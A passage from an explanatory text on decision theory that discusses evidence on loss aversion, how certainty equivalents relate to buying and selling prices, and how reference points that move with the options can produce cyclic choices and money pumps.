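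Loss aversion can produce a low correlation between buying and selling prices. In the formulas above, greater loss aversion lowers the buying price and raises the selling price, while other differences in taste can move both in the same direction. But then more loss-averse people should have a larger gap between the two prices. Chapman and colleagues found no such relationship, which is evidence against loss aversion as the explanation of the gap.

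Loss aversion may also be less common than experiments with students suggest. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman et al., 2022) found that about half of American adults were loss tolerant, and that many accepted bets with a negative expected value. The woman's factor of 2.25 may therefore fit the average student well but many other people poorly.

Researchers also dispute whether these patterns show attitudes to risk at all. Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity*, described sure payments in the same complicated way as lotteries. For example, he would replace the coin bet with its average, a certain 50. People valued many of these sure payments as if they were risky, which suggests they had trouble working out what the options were worth. In a 2025 comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues replied that many participants had misunderstood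 the task. Participants who answered the comprehension questions correctly mostly valued the sure payments accurately, but still showed the usual patterns for lotteries.

### What one number still means

A single number can still be useful for someone whose choices depend on a reference point, if that point stays fixed. The woman with the 1992 value function has a monotone, secular order over gains and losses, so every bounded payoff has a certainty equivalent, and she always chooses the payoff with the higher one. If her reference point is her current wealth, her certainty equivalents do not change when she becomes richer and gets used to her new wealth.

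We cannot work out from her certainty equivalents what she would pay to exchange one payoff for another. The coin bet has a certainty equivalent of 45.5, and she would indeed rather receive the bet than a sure 45. But she would pay only 28.5 for a ticket to the bet, so a shop that priced the ticket at 45.5 would not sell her one. An insurer or adviser who wants to use her certainty equivalents therefore has to know which payments she will count as losses.

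If the reference point moves with the payoffs, the result depends on how it moves. Suppose a man uses each bet itself as the reference point, counts losses 2.25 times and adds the resulting gains and losses to the bet's expected value. He compares the coin bet's payoff with another independent draw from the same bet. He therefore has a one-in-four chance of a gain of 100 and a one-in-four chance of a loss of 100, and values the bet at

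50 + ¼·100 − ¼·225 = 18.75.

Adding a sure sum to both outcomes raises this value by the same amount. His certainty equivalents are therefore translation invariant, and they give his buying and selling prices if he evaluates every trade by this rule. However, he values a 10 per cent chance of winning 1 at −0.0125, so he would pay to get rid of a gamble that cannot lose him money.

If the reference point depends on both options in a choice, there may be no such number at all. Suppose another man takes the largest sum he can be sure of getting as his reference point, counts losses double and averages the gains and losses. He compares three payoffs:

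- F pays 400 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise.
- G pays 98 or 40 with equal probability.
- H is a sure 58.

| Choice | Reference point | Scores | He chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F or G | 40 | F: 30, G: 29 | F |
| G or H | 58 | G: 2, H: 0 | G |
| H or F | 58 | H: 0, F: −1.5 | H |

Adding the same sum to all three payoffs never changes these choices, because the reference point rises by that sum too. But the choices form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers can rank the payoffs, and a trader could use the person choosing as a money pump, charging for each swap around the cycle. Translation invariance gives every risk a price only when the choices come from a preference order.

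An adviser can avoid the problem by asking a client to choose between final totals. In both Problems 11 and 12, the client would then choose between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 2,000 or 1,000, so she would need only one certainty equivalent to decide. Bleichrodt and colleagues report wide, though not universal, agreement that it is irrational to change one's choice because of the description. But a certainty equivalent obtained this way may not predict what the client would do in a shop or a casino, where nobody adds up the totals for her.
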